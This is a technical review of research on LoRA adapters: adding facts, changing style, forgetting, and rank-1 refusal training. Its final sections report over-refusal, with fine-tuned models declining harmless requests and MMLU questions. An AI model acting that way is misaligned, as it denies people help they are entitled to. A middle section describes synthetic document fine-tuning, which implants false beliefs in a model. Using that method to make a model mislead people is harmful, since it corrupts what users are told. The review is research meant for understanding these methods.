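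Some of their results look more like a general loss of accuracy. In one experiment with 30 updates to Qwen3.5-9B, the model got 79.6% of its previously correct answers wrong on questions two links away from the updated fact, and 74.6% wrong on questions five links away. In another, they trained the model on 100 updates at once, and it got 89.9% of its previously correct answers wrong on questions about entirely different people and things. They also used 50 unrelated questions to check for a general decline, but do not give the scores.

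Some of the errors may only be changes in wording. The scoring ignored capital letters, punctuation and known alternative names, but otherwise required an exact match. A model that began to answer in full sentences would therefore have been marked wrong, even when the answer was correct.

The study has no MLP adapters for comparison, so we can't tell whether placing the adapters in attention caused the damage. The training procedure contributed to it. Adding a penalty that kept the model's responses to 100 well-connected facts close to the original ones reduced the average share of lost answers from 79.8% to 68.0% in the experiment with 30 updates. All the updates used the same learning rate, and a lower one might have done less harm.

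### Reciting a fact and using it

A model can have learned a text and still be unable to answer questions about it. In the experiments with stories and patient records, some adapters learned to predict the documents' text. Once the text was no longer available, they answered questions hardly better than the model without an adapter. Adapters trained on questions and answers about the same documents scored between 0.19 and 0.26. Very few of the training questions resembled the test questions, so the model had to do more than repeat answers it had seen.

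Putting the document in the prompt during question-and-answer training lowered the adapters' scores to about 0.11 to 0.13. The model could find each answer in the prompt, so training did little to make the adapter store it.

Back and colleagues found the same advantage for questions and answers when they trained adapters on the introductions of 15 recent research papers. Another model graded the answers from 0 to 10. With Llama-3.1-8B, the adapters trained on the original text scored 3.2, and those trained on 40 questions and answers scored 5.9. Those trained on a mixture of the original text, questions, summaries and rewritten versions scored 6.8. The adapters all had rank 16 by default, so the improvement came from the data.

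Results on FinQA suggest that a model can also calculate with facts from an adapter. The questions require it to pick out figures from a company report and combine them in a formula. Qwen3-8B answered 2.9% of them correctly without the report, 49.0% with the adapter for the right report and 66.8% with the report in its prompt. On TechQA, where the answer is a passage from a technical document, it scored almost as high with the adapter (74.3%) as with the document (74.7%). Facts in an adapter therefore seem harder to calculate with than facts in the prompt, although the training questions may also have suited one test better than the other.

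A higher rank does little for questions about facts that were not in the training data. Dhankhar, Baha and Saparov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for HyperNetwork-Based Knowledge Injection in Large Language Models*, mainly study networks that generate adapters, but they also trained ordinary ones for comparison. They used 1.25 million questions based on facts from Wikidata, an open database, and tested the model on facts that did not occur in training. For ranks r from 2 to 64, the loss on new questions closely followed

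0.102 × r^(−0.913) + 0.537

This gives 0.591 at rank 2, 0.545 at rank 16 and 0.539 at rank 64. The formula never goes below 0.537, however high the rank. Using a larger model lowered the loss far more than raising the rank did. With rank-16 adapters, the fitted loss fell from about 0.56 for a model with 1.5 billion parameters to about 0.32 for one with 14 billion.

The adapter could not have supplied the facts in this test, because they were not in its training data. The model must have learned them in pretraining or inferred them, and the adapter probably taught it mainly how to answer questions of this type. That would take little capacity, and it would explain why increasing the rank soon stopped helping while the size of the model mattered so much. Some of what the adapter learned also depended on the wording. On questions from three subjects absent from training, the lowest loss at any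 rank was 0.562, and it rose to 0.800 when Dhankhar and colleagues had another model rephrase the questions.

### How firmly a model holds an added fact

A model may give a new answer when asked but abandon it when a user objects. Researchers have studied this with synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model on many generated news articles, textbook passages and other texts that all treat a false claim as true. The aim is for the model to answer and reason as if it believed the claim.

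The texts don't have to look genuine for this to work. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), a Llama model rated the documents on most subjects as highly synthetic, often nearly as synthetic as documents that opened with a warning that they were. Training on them still changed its beliefs. Afterward, the model also rated documents about the false fact as more realistic than before.

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) compares synthetic document fine-tuning with a method that keeps the facts in the prompt. The second method trains a model on documents that agree with a fact stated in a marked part of the prompt, so that the model learns to treat facts in that position as true. This worked better than telling an ordinary model to believe something. But when a user pushed back over several turns, the model gave up these beliefs more easily than beliefs from synthetic document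 fine-tuning.

Facts may therefore be harder to dislodge when training has put them into the weights. The amount of training could also explain the difference, since the study used 10,000 documents for each fact in the weights and only about 200 to 500 for each fact in the prompt. Most of the adapter experiments asked for a new fact only once, which would not show how firmly the model holds it.

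## Can an adapter change style without changing what the model knows?

An adapter can change a model's style and leave most of its knowledge intact, but LoRA doesn't guarantee this. The outcome depends on the training data, the learning rate and the length of training. No published experiment seems to have directly tested some engineers' assumption that style is stored in the attention layers and knowledge in the MLPs.

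Style here means an answer's format, tone, length and opening. It does not include the facts in the answer or what the model is willing to do. A refusal often opens with a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry", but whether the model refuses is not a matter of style.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Zhou and colleagues proposed in *LIMA* (2023) that alignment, meaning the training that turns a base model into an assistant, mostly teaches style. Under their superficial alignment hypothesis, a model learns almost all of its knowledge and abilities during pretraining, and alignment only teaches it which formats to use with people. They fine-tuned a model on 1,000 carefully chosen examples. Evaluators tended to prefer its answers to those of Alpaca 65B, which was trained on 52 times as much data. They also rated its answers at least as good as those of Google's Bard in 58% of cases.

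This evidence is indirect, since 1,000 examples might also teach some abilities. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) compares base and tuned models token by token. The researchers gave the base model a question and the tuned model's answer up to a given point, then checked how highly it ranked the tuned model's next token. For Llama-2-7B and its chat version, the base model ranked that token first at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%. Results were similar for two other pairs of models.

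Most of the remaining tokens were stylistic, such as "Thank", "However" and "Here". In an answer about dog breeds, the tuned model produced the word "Chihuahua", and the base model would have produced the same word given the same opening. The two models also differed less as an answer went on.

Counting tokens can understate a difference, though. At every position, the base model saw the tuned model's own text up to that point, so the test measured how well it could continue a good answer, not whether it could have produced one. The test also counted all tokens equally, but 7% of a 200-token answer is 14 tokens, and one of them could be the digit that makes a calculation right or wrong. Lin and colleagues also classed refusal words, such as "cannot" and "sorry", as style, although these can turn an answer into a refusal.

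Their second experiment avoids the first of these problems because the base model wrote the whole answer itself. They left the weights unchanged and used a prompt containing some general instructions and three examples in a helpful, well-organized style. With this prompt, the base versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-2-70B matched or beat their tuned versions in ratings by GPT-4, so the base models must have had most of the knowledge these answers required.

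### Does further training add more than style?

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) objected in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* that earlier tests had mostly used chat questions, where style counts for a lot. They trained Llama and Mistral models on up to 10,000 examples of mathematics, programming, instruction following and multi-step questions. Accuracy kept rising with the number of examples D, roughly in proportion to D^(1/b), where b is a constant fitted to each model and task.

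They also trained two copies of Llama-3-8B on 1,000 examples each, one on LIMA examples and the other on math problems. The LIMA copy solved 14.7% of GSM8K problems, and the math copy solved 46.5%. But GPT-4o preferred the LIMA copy's answers in 84.4% of comparisons and the math copy's in 0.24%. A model judge can evidently favor style over correctness, which also weakens the evidence from GPT-4's ratings in the study by Lin and colleagues.

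Raghavendra and colleagues then sorted the wrong answers by type of error. Formatting errors stopped falling after about 100 examples, while reasoning errors continued to fall. This is good evidence that a model learns a format quickly. It doesn't show that the later training created new abilities because, as they acknowledge, the model may have been learning to apply abilities it already had.

Another of their results shows how hard it is to measure what a model knows separately from how it answers. They wrote questions about 100 news events that happened after the model's pretraining data ended. The base model answered 8% of the direct questions correctly. After training on multi-step questions that contained no information about these events, it answered 32% correctly. The model can't have learned about the events from that training, so it must have become better at guessing or at using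 related knowledge.

Later work tried to define "superficial" more precisely. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) defines superficial knowledge as whatever a base model can gain from retraining only its last layer, the unembedding matrix. Retraining that matrix was enough to match aligned models on tests of safety and toxic language, but not on grade-school math or TruthfulQA.

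Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, see no reason to limit the definition to the last step. They measure instead how much information it takes to adapt the model by any method:

C(T_δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on task T, given a model with weights θ

The program can contain a prompt, compressed training examples or an adapter. The hypothesis is then that, given a pretrained model, short programs reach high scores on many difficult tasks. No one can calculate the shortest length exactly, but the length of any program that works is an upper limit.

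On GSM8K, the three base models in the study scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the score of the largest, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%. A program that short can hold little information about arithmetic, so the model must already have been able to solve most of the problems. A program about 275 times as long raised the score to 78.4%, and even the longest programs did not do much better.

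This partly settles the dispute with Raghavendra and colleagues. A small amount of information can bring most of the improvement, while the last few points may take far more. Model size also matters. SmolLM3, with 3 billion weights, stopped improving on GSM8K only when the program reached about 6 gigabytes. Its best score was 58.4% starting from the pretrained weights and 82.8% starting from the version its developers had trained further. That further training included GSM8K problems, so the comparison may exaggerate the gain, but a gain this large is hard to attribute to style alone.

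*Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers* (2025) suggests why a low-rank adapter might be well suited to teaching a format. It analyzes a simplified one-layer transformer whose MLP stores facts during pretraining. When this model is then trained on questions and answers, a low-rank part aligned with the question-and-answer format dominates the gradient. A low-rank adapter can therefore learn the format and apply it to facts that never appear in fine-tuning, provided that the training questions cover enough of the ways those facts were expressed in pretraining. Real models have many layers, so this is only a possible mechanism for them.

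### What LoRA and full fine-tuning learn from instructions

Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning*, concluded that LoRA learns little from instruction data except style, while full fine-tuning learns new content and often gets it wrong. They trained Llama-2 models and two others on between 1,000 and 326,000 examples. Their adapters had rank 8, and ranks from 2 to 32 made no substantial difference. They tested the models on 800 varied instructions, with ratings from GPT-4 and human experts, and also applied Lin and colleagues' token comparison.

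LoRA changed the models' token probabilities much less than full fine-tuning did, and more data barely increased the change. LoRA's effect was largest in the first 5% of each sentence and dropped sharply after that. It changed stylistic tokens the most, such as "However" and "typically". Full fine-tuning changed all kinds of tokens, more evenly across each sentence.

These differences also affected accuracy. LoRA models trained on 1,000 general examples gave more factual and useful answers than fully fine-tuned models trained on 326,000. They also did better on medical questions than a model fully fine-tuned on 52,000 medical examples. Human experts traced 87% of 1,000 false or unhelpful phrases in the fully fine-tuned models' answers to training examples about similar concepts, compared with 13.9% of 500 such phrases in the LoRA models' answers. One fully fine-tuned model, asked about the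 longest and shortest English words, borrowed material from examples about the longest basketball tournament and the smallest atom.

The same study shows that a change of style can itself make answers less accurate. The LIMA examples are long and detailed, and a model fully fine-tuned on them wrote long answers even on subjects it had learned little about. These answers often began correctly and then included made-up details. Ghosh and colleagues used GPT-4 to shorten the training answers and trained another model on the shorter versions. Its answers had less depth but were more factual and more helpful. The longer style may not have erased any knowledge, but it required details that the model had not learned.

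The finding that LoRA learns only style does not always hold. Ghosh and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00005 for both LoRA and full fine-tuning. Biderman and colleagues searched for the best rate for each method and found that LoRA needs a rate about ten times as high as full fine-tuning does, often between 0.00005 and 0.0005. The adapters in the Ghosh study may therefore have changed the models so little partly because they trained too slowly.

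With tuned learning rates, LoRA learned much more than style. After instruction training on code, a rank-256 adapter on Llama-2-7B scored 0.498 on HumanEval, compared with 0.497 for full fine-tuning. On GSM8K, LoRA's best score was 0.634 and full fine-tuning's was 0.642. Biderman and colleagues also trained on the same 326,000-example mixture as Ghosh and colleagues, and even lower-rank adapters matched full fine-tuning in chat quality, math and general knowledge. The memorization experiments showed that adapters can also store new facts. Ghosh and colleagues limited their conclusions to general instruction data and noted that training for a particular skill might work differently.

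### Style in attention, knowledge in MLPs?

If style and knowledge depended on different matrices, an engineer could train one adapter for each and combine them. In *LoRA-Augmented Generation (LAG) for Knowledge-Intensive Language Tasks*, Fleshman and Van Durme (2025) divided a library of adapters for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct this way. They trained a rank-8 adapter on the attention matrices for each of five types of task, such as fact checking and conversation, and a rank-6 adapter on the MLP matrices for each of 1,000 Wikipedia articles. At each token and layer, the system computes a · x for the input x and each adapter's strongest input direction a, and keeps the 20 adapters with the largest absolute values. From these, it picks the adapter whose full set of input directions responds most strongly to x. It selects task adapters and knowledge adapters separately.

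The system reached 92.1% of the same library's performance when the researchers supplied the right adapters, compared with 59.5% for the model without adapters. Fleshman and Van Durme chose the MLPs for knowledge because earlier research suggested that these layers store facts. They did not try the reverse arrangement or put both kinds of adapter in the same matrices, so the result does not show that the two kinds are in the right places.

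The adapters' training data would have separated the two functions wherever the adapters were placed. The task adapters were trained on questions about articles outside the library, so they couldn't learn the facts in the test. The knowledge adapters were trained on rewritten articles, not on the tasks. The system might therefore have worked about as well with a different placement.

Back and colleagues, among others, found that MLP adapters store facts better than attention adapters. This is some evidence for half of the plan, but it doesn't show that attention adapters are better for style or that they leave knowledge unchanged. In the editing experiments, adapters on the query and value matrices damaged the model's knowledge of many unrelated facts.

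A study of literary style gives the closest evidence, and it suggests that attention adapters learn content along with style. Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *EDITORS Know Your Style!*, trained rank-8 adapters on the query, key and value matrices of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to imitate 30 authors. To make the adapters focus on style, they first had another model rewrite the training passages as plain factual statements and trained a temporary adapter on those. The strongest input directions of this adapter served as an estimate of where the model represents content. With these directions as the columns of a matrix V, the method replaces each input x to the chosen attention matrices by

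x′ = x − VVᵀx

This removes the part of x that lies along the content directions. For example, if V contains only the direction (1, 0, 0), the input (3, 5, 1) becomes (0, 5, 1). The researchers then trained the final adapter on the authors' original text with this filter in place.

The researchers asked the model for passages in each author's style on seven set topics, such as a stranded group that works together to survive. Six classifiers judged the style, and a text-overlap score measured copying from the author's books. When the filter was on throughout training, the passages scored 55.1 for style, 68.2 for keeping to the topic and 27.4 for overlap. When the attention adapter spent the first half of its training on the original text without the filter, the style score was almost the same, at 54.1, but the topic score fell to 39.2 and the overlap rose to 45.6.

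An adapter confined to attention had therefore learned much of what the authors wrote about, as well as how they wrote. The filter reduced the influence of subject matter without weakening the style, so the two are at least partly separable. However, four of the six style classifiers came from the same method, and a classifier can recognize an author by subject matter as well as style. The filter also changes the inputs to the frozen attention matrices, so the improvement didn't come from the adapter alone.

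*Learning When to Attend* (2026) froze the MLPs for a related reason, to protect existing knowledge while teaching Qwen models to handle very long texts. Training only the attention layers and the small rescaling steps between layers gave better results than training the whole model. This supports freezing the MLPs for that task, but the study trained full matrices rather than adapters and was not about style.

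A direct test would be to train attention and MLP adapters of equal size on the same style, each at its best learning rate, and measure how much the model's style changes and how much knowledge it loses. Without such a test, the idea that style is in attention and knowledge is in the MLPs remains a design assumption.

### How much existing knowledge does an adapter damage?

Biderman and colleagues measured how much Llama-2-7B forgot when trained on programming or mathematics. They averaged its accuracy on three multiple-choice tests of common sense and school science. The tests compare the probabilities the model assigns to the given options, so a change in the model's phrasing should have little effect on the score. The table shows this average after long training. A lower score means more forgetting.

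| Training data | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | LoRA rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, plain text | 0.545 | 0.617 | 256 |
| Code, instructions | 0.414 | 0.509 | 64 |
| Math, plain text | 0.613 | 0.616 | 256 |
| Math, instructions | 0.559 | 0.567 | 256 |

LoRA preserved much more of what the model already knew than full fine-tuning did after training on code, but hardly more after training on math. Part of the advantage on code comes from learning less, since rank-64 adapters also scored lower on programming. But the rank-256 adapter trained on code instructions matched full fine-tuning on HumanEval and still forgot less. On math instructions, full fine-tuning balanced learning and forgetting better.

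Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, argue that LoRA's advantage depends on the choice of learning rate. Biderman and colleagues compared each method at the rate where it learned best. Full fine-tuning at a rate below its best learns a little less but forgets much less, so Liu and colleagues compared the methods over a range of rates. On GPT-2, when fine-tuning used the same optimizer as pretraining, they found for every LoRA model a fully fine-tuned model that had learned at least as much and forgotten less.

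They found the same for Llama-2-7B, but only after one pass through a set of math instructions, a setting in which Biderman and colleagues had also found full fine-tuning preferable. They tested code only on the much smaller GPT-2, so LoRA may still have an advantage for code on larger models. Shuttleworth and colleagues' single-task results also favored LoRA. Low rank therefore often limits forgetting, but a carefully chosen learning rate can do the same for full fine-tuning.

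Studies also disagree about whether a lower rank protects knowledge. Biderman and colleagues found that higher-rank adapters learned more and forgot more. Liu and colleagues found that higher ranks gave a better balance between learning and forgetting. *Subspace Geometry Governs Catastrophic Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) reports nearly identical forgetting at ranks from 1 to 32 when successive tasks change the model in almost unrelated directions. It attributes this to the gradients having an effective rank close to 1 whatever the adapter's nominal rank, which left the extra directions largely unused. But on realistic tasks, forgetting varied by 10% to 19% across ranks.

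Narula, Sharma and colleagues, in *Capacity-Gated Forgetting in LoRA Fine-Tuning*, by contrast, found that rank had a dominant effect. They trained Qwen3.5-9B-Base on questions from the US medical licensing exam and tested it on the 57 subjects of MMLU. They describe two regimes, separated by the ratio

ρ = r/d

where r is the rank and d a dimension against which they compare it. Below a ratio of about 1, the model forgot about equally in all subjects. Above it, forgetting depended on how close a subject was to the medical training data. If d were the width of the residual stream, which is in the thousands for models of this size, every ordinary adapter would fall far below the threshold. The threshold would matter in practice only if d were much smaller.

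The results with replay, which mixes other material into the training data to preserve old abilities, are easier to apply. Without replay, the model had a forgetting score of 0.352. Adding 50 real examples reduced it to 0.180, and adding 100 reduced it to 0.142. With 100 "endogenous" examples, a name that suggests the model wrote them, the score fell to 0.070. Accuracy on the medical questions stayed between 77.5% and 78.5% in the runs compared, so replay had little effect on it.

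Engineers can also protect knowledge by penalizing changes to the weights that matter most for it. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) uses a sample of data representing the old abilities to estimate which weights these are. The penalty reduced forgetting by roughly 4 percentage points compared with ordinary LoRA, and a single setting controls the trade-off between keeping old knowledge and learning new material.

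Replay probably works by keeping training from disrupting something that many answers depend on. A hundred examples can cover only a small part of what MMLU tests, so they are unlikely to work by refreshing individual facts. The intruder dimensions described earlier fit this explanation, because weakening them reversed part of the forgetting. A model that scores worse after fine-tuning may therefore still hold much of the knowledge it seems to have lost.

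## How small an adapter can teach a model to refuse?

Rank-1 adapters can teach a language model to refuse harmful requests, even when they modify only one matrix in each of 16 layers. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, showed this on a model with 14 billion weights. An adapter of this kind would have about 295,000 trained parameters in Llama-3.1-8B, and it has roughly as many in their model. The adapted model refused direct harmful requests and could still solve hard problems. Their tests do not show how often it also refused harmless requests, a common side effect of this kind of training.

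### The safety tax

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Training a model to do this often weakens its refusals, so developers may train it to refuse again afterward. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, found that this second step can damage the model's reasoning. They used s1.1-32B, a reasoning model built on an ordinary Qwen model. Reasoning training had raised the share of harmful questions that the model answered harmfully from 16.7% to 60.4%. Full fine-tuning on 1,000 refusals cut this share to 0.8%, but it also reduced average accuracy on three math and science tests from 63.4% to 32.5%.

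Huang and colleagues call this loss the safety tax. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines it as the drop in a model's reasoning score after safety training. By this definition, refusing to solve a math problem counts the same as getting it wrong.

The training data, called DirectRefusal, pair each harmful request with a refusal. The same short thought, "I should not answer this question!", comes before every refusal. Huang and colleagues also tried examples from SafeChain, a dataset in which long reasoning comes before each answer. Training on these examples lowered accuracy by only 7.1 points, but the model still gave harmful answers to 30.8% of the harmful questions.

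### Refusal training at rank 1

Xue and Mirzasoleiman suspected that full fine-tuning changes more of the model than refusal requires. Earlier research had linked refusal to one or a few directions in a model, but when they fully fine-tuned their 14B model on DirectRefusal, the updates had a stable rank of about 40 to 100 in most layers. The extra changes might disturb weights the model needs for reasoning, and a low-rank adapter would avoid most of those changes.

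They tested this on three models that DeepSeek had trained on reasoning text from its much larger R1 model. Two were Qwen models with 7 and 14 billion weights, and the third was a Llama model with 8 billion. They trained each model on DirectRefusal, with full fine-tuning for five passes through the data and with LoRA for ten. The standard adapter had rank 1 and covered the MLP matrices in every layer.

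To measure safety, they gave the models the 310 harmful requests in StrongREJECT and had another model, Llama-Guard-3-8B, judge whether each response was safe. They measured reasoning on AIME 2024 (competition mathematics), GPQA (graduate-level science) and two programming tests, HumanEval+ and MBPP+. For each reasoning question, they sampled eight answers and calculated the share that were correct.

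The models with adapters became about as safe as the fully fine-tuned ones, and their reasoning accuracy stayed close to the original. Accuracy dropped slightly in some cases, such as the 14B model on programming, but the 7B model improved. The results were similar when the researchers measured safety with BeaverTails, a second set of harmful questions.

However, they used a learning rate of 0.00005 for both methods. Full fine-tuning usually works best at a much lower rate than LoRA, so it might have preserved more of the reasoning at a lower rate. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (Mou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used a rate ten times as high for LoRA as for full fine-tuning, and LoRA still did much less damage. LoRA's advantage therefore doesn't seem to come only from using the same rate for both methods.

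LoRA does not always avoid the safety tax. In *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (2026), LoRA training on SafeChain lowered the math accuracy of reasoning models by about 20%, even though the training data also included reasoning problems. These models included the three that Xue and Mirzasoleiman used.

Changing the training data can also avoid most of the safety tax, even without a low-rank adapter. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue that the tax arises because refusal data differ so much from the model's own text. They had s1.1-7B rewrite the DirectRefusal examples in its own words before training. Full fine-tuning on the original examples cut the model's average reasoning accuracy from 57.8% to 18.5%. With the rewritten examples, accuracy was 48.7%, and the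 model still responded safely to 96.3% of harmful requests.

Xie and colleagues also report that LoRA failed on the original DirectRefusal examples. With a rank-16 adapter, the model gave safe responses to 38.3% of harmful requests, the same as before training. Its scores on all three safety tests were also unchanged, which suggests that the adapter had almost no effect in that run. With the rewritten examples, the same setup gave safe responses to 98.7% of harmful requests.

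### Rank, matrices and layers

Xue and Mirzasoleiman used the 14B model to find out how small the adapter could be. For each type of adapter, they saved a checkpoint after every pass through the data. They then compared the checkpoints that no other checkpoint of the same type beat on both safety and reasoning.

The first experiment varied the rank of adapters on the MLPs. Rank 1 gave the best balance on AIME and the best or nearly the best on GPQA. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points, and choosing checkpoints by their test results favors those that scored well by chance. The experiment is good evidence that rank 1 is enough, but weak evidence that it is better than higher ranks.

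Rank 1 may be enough because the model can already recognize harmful requests. In *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models*, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave reasoning models requests and compared the probabilities the models assigned to "benign" and "harmful" as descriptions of each one. The models separated harmful requests from harmless ones almost perfectly, yet they complied with most of the harmful ones. An adapter may only have to connect this distinction to a refusal.

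A model can also learn to refuse from very few examples. When Xie and colleagues fully fine-tuned s1.1-7B on ten DirectRefusal examples, the share of safe responses rose from 38.3% to 89.3%. With 1,000 examples, it reached 99.5%. Ten examples can't teach a model what makes requests harmful in general, so the model must have learned most of this earlier.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman then compared different placements of rank-1 adapters. Adapting only the MLPs worked about as well as adapting both the MLPs and attention. Within the MLPs, adapting only the up matrices was often as good as adapting the up, gate and down matrices together, and better on the two programming tests. Adapting only the gate matrices worked less well, and adapting only the down matrices was clearly worse.

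The researchers don't know why the up matrix works best. One possible reason, which no one seems to have tested, is that the gate limits the effect of an up adapter. If the adapter changes up · x by δ, the neuron's activation changes by Swish(gate · x) × δ, which is close to zero when the gate is closed. An up adapter therefore mainly affects neurons that the input already activates, and these neurons can differ between a harmful request and a math problem. By contrast, a rank-1 adapter on the down matrix can only add multiples of one fixed vector to the stream.

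To compare depths, the researchers put rank-1 adapters on the up matrices of 16 of the model's 48 layers at a time. Adapting layers 17 to 32 gave a better balance than adapting layers 5 to 20 or 25 to 40. It did as well as adapting all 48 layers on AIME and GPQA, and slightly worse on programming. The middle range shares four layers with the early one and eight with the late one, so the experiment locates the best layers only roughly. It also shows where training works well, which may not be where the original model produces refusals.

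Xue and Mirzasoleiman left testing adapters on attention alone to future work. *ThinkSafe* (2026) shows that rank-32 adapters on only the query and value matrices can also teach refusal. It trained each model on refusals the model had generated itself. Afterward, Qwen3-8B gave harmful responses to 0.32% of StrongREJECT requests and an average of 5.6% across three safety tests. *Safety for Whom?* (López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average was about 26% before training. Refusal training therefore doesn't have to change the MLPs, although it's unclear whether rank-1 adapters on attention would be enough.

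### A theory of why low rank protects other skills

To explain their results, Xue and Mirzasoleiman analyzed a much simpler model, a single weight matrix that multiplies an input. The matrix starts out perfect at an old skill, representing reasoning, and is then trained on a new task, representing refusal. Apart from a little noise, the inputs for the old skill are perpendicular to those for the new task.

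The noise makes full fine-tuning destructive in this model. Inputs for the new task contain small random amounts of the directions that the old skill uses, and the old weights turn this noise into small errors on the new task. Full fine-tuning can remove these errors by erasing the old weights, and nothing in the new training data discourages this. Training until the error on the new task is as low as possible therefore erases the old skill.

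Suppose the new task requires r_new of the adapter's r directions. Under the theory's assumptions, learning the new task reduces the error more than removing noise does, so the adapter uses its first r_new directions for that. It spends any spare ones on erasing the strongest directions of the old skill. This gives the main result:

error on the old skill ≤ C × (r − r_new) / d_old + a small term

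C is the error of a model that has lost the old skill completely, and d_old is the old skill's intrinsic dimension, defined as the stable rank of its weight matrix. The formula applies when r is at least r_new.

Suppose the old skill's matrix has 100 equal singular values, so its intrinsic dimension is 100. If the new task needs one direction and the adapter has rank 3, the two spare directions can cause at most 2% of the maximum error, plus the small term. If the old skill's intrinsic dimension is only 1.2, one spare direction could cause up to 83% of the maximum error.

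The adapter must also be large enough to learn the new task. Its error on that task is at least C × (1 − r/d_new), where r is the adapter's rank and d_new is the task's intrinsic dimension, so a rank-1 adapter can't do well on a task with an intrinsic dimension of 50. LoRA should therefore work best when the new task is simple and the old skill is complex. In simulations with a new task of dimension 1.2, a wide range of ranks worked well for both tasks when the old skill had dimension 118.5, but no rank did when the old skill also had dimension 1.2.

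Xue and Mirzasoleiman argue that refusal is low-dimensional and reasoning is high-dimensional, but they did not measure the dimension of reasoning. Real training also stops long before full fine-tuning would erase everything. The theory explains how limiting the rank could protect a skill, but it does not show that this happened in the DeepSeek models.

### A model on which the method failed

The theory predicts that LoRA will protect a simple skill less well than a complex one. Xue and Mirzasoleiman tested this with Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, which was trained to follow instructions but not to do long reasoning. They trained it to refuse, then measured its remaining abilities with three short language-understanding tests, COPA, MultiRC and CB. They found that LoRA no longer gave a good balance between safety and the model's other abilities, and suggest that following instructions is less complex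 than reasoning and has a lower intrinsic dimension, so spare rank harms it more.

This is weak support for the theory. The model was also much smaller than the others, and the tests were different. In the theory, the damage comes from spare rank, but a rank-1 adapter has no spare rank because every new task needs at least one direction. If the researchers used their standard rank of 1 here, the formula predicts almost no damage, however simple the old skill is.

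Mou and colleagues also got good results with LoRA on several larger models trained to follow instructions rather than to reason at length. They used 4,000 jailbreaks (prompts that disguise a harmful request to get around a model's refusals), each paired with a safe response. The table shows their results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with harmful responses measured on the WildJailbreak test.

| Training | Harmful responses | MMLU | MATH-500 | HumanEval |
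|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.3% | 54.5 | 45.8 | 68.6 |
| Full, safety data only | 0.05% | 9.3 | 32.6 | 66.3 |
| Full, with general examples | 15.3% | 63.4 | 42.0 | 64.6 |
| LoRA, safety data only | 0.45% | 53.5 | 45.6 | 68.4 |

LoRA made the model almost as safe as full fine-tuning on the same data did, with little loss of other abilities. Adding general examples to full fine-tuning protected most of those abilities but undid much of the gain in safety. LoRA preserved Mistral-7B's abilities less well, and its score on MT-Bench, a test of open-ended conversation, fell from 6.55 to 6.20. Still, these results make it unlikely that LoRA preserves abilities only in reasoning models.

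### Lost ability or refusal?

The MMLU score of 9.3 is far below what guessing would give, so lost knowledge can't explain it. Mou and colleagues read the responses of their fully fine-tuned models and found that the models often refused harmless requests. On MMLU, the model was probably failing to answer at all.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman noticed something similar in programming. The standard version of their test starts the model's response with a line that introduces a Python script. They removed this line because it made fully fine-tuned models write code they would otherwise often have refused to write. They suspect that the line also explains why an earlier study found high programming scores after full fine-tuning, which would mean that those models could still program.

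Part of the safety tax may therefore come from the model learning to refuse ordinary problems too, which doesn't fit a theory in which training erases the old skill. LoRA may also have an advantage because a small adapter extends refusal to fewer unrelated requests.

### Overlap with the model's main directions

Mou and colleagues propose a geometric explanation for why LoRA does less harm. For each weight matrix, they compared the eight strongest input directions of the original weights with the eight strongest of the safety update. They measured the cosine similarity of every pair, which is 0 for perpendicular directions and 1 for identical ones. The highest similarities were typically below 0.1 for LoRA and above 0.4 for full fine-tuning. They conclude that LoRA's safety update occupies a separate part of the space, where it does not interfere with other abilities.

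The low overlap may partly reflect LoRA's random initialization. An adapter's input directions are combinations of the rows of A, which start as random numbers. Two random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space typically have a similarity of about 0.016, and the largest of many thousands of such values would be around 0.06, so a value below 0.1 is close to what chance alone would produce. But the training data also made a difference, since adapters trained on finance and on code overlapped more with the original weights and did more damage.

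An adapter that overlaps little with the eight directions can still interfere with the thousands of weaker directions that the original matrix also responds to. With other measures, Xue and Mirzasoleiman found only slightly less overlap for LoRA than for full fine-tuning. They also reduced the overlap by removing the parts of a finished adapter that lay along the 64 strongest directions of the original weights. This weakened the refusals, so they scaled up what was left. The balance improved on some tests but not on others, which suggests that overlap is at most part of the explanation.

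The models' internal states give better evidence. Mou and colleagues compared these states before and after training, at the last token of ordinary requests and of jailbreaks. LoRA's weight updates were larger than those of full fine-tuning in most layers, but they changed the states less on ordinary requests and more on jailbreaks. We would expect this if the adapter responds to a direction that is strong in harmful requests and weak in others, so that a · x is large only when the model should refuse.

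Mou and colleagues found that rank had only a slight effect, though very high ranks could weaken the safety gain and very low ones could do more damage to general performance. They got their best results on a 14B model at rank 16, while Xue and Mirzasoleiman found that rank 1 was enough for a model of the same size. The studies used different models and data. The task may also matter, since recognizing a disguised request could take more capacity than refusing an obvious one.

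### Refusing too much

A model that refused every request would get a perfect safety score on StrongREJECT. The reasoning tests would reveal a model that refused math problems, but not one that refused the question "Where can I buy something to weed my garden with?" A safety-trained model that In and colleagues studied refused this question because of the word "weed". The judge model, Llama-Guard-3, can't detect such refusals either because, as *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) points out, it correctly labels the refusal of a harmless request as safe.

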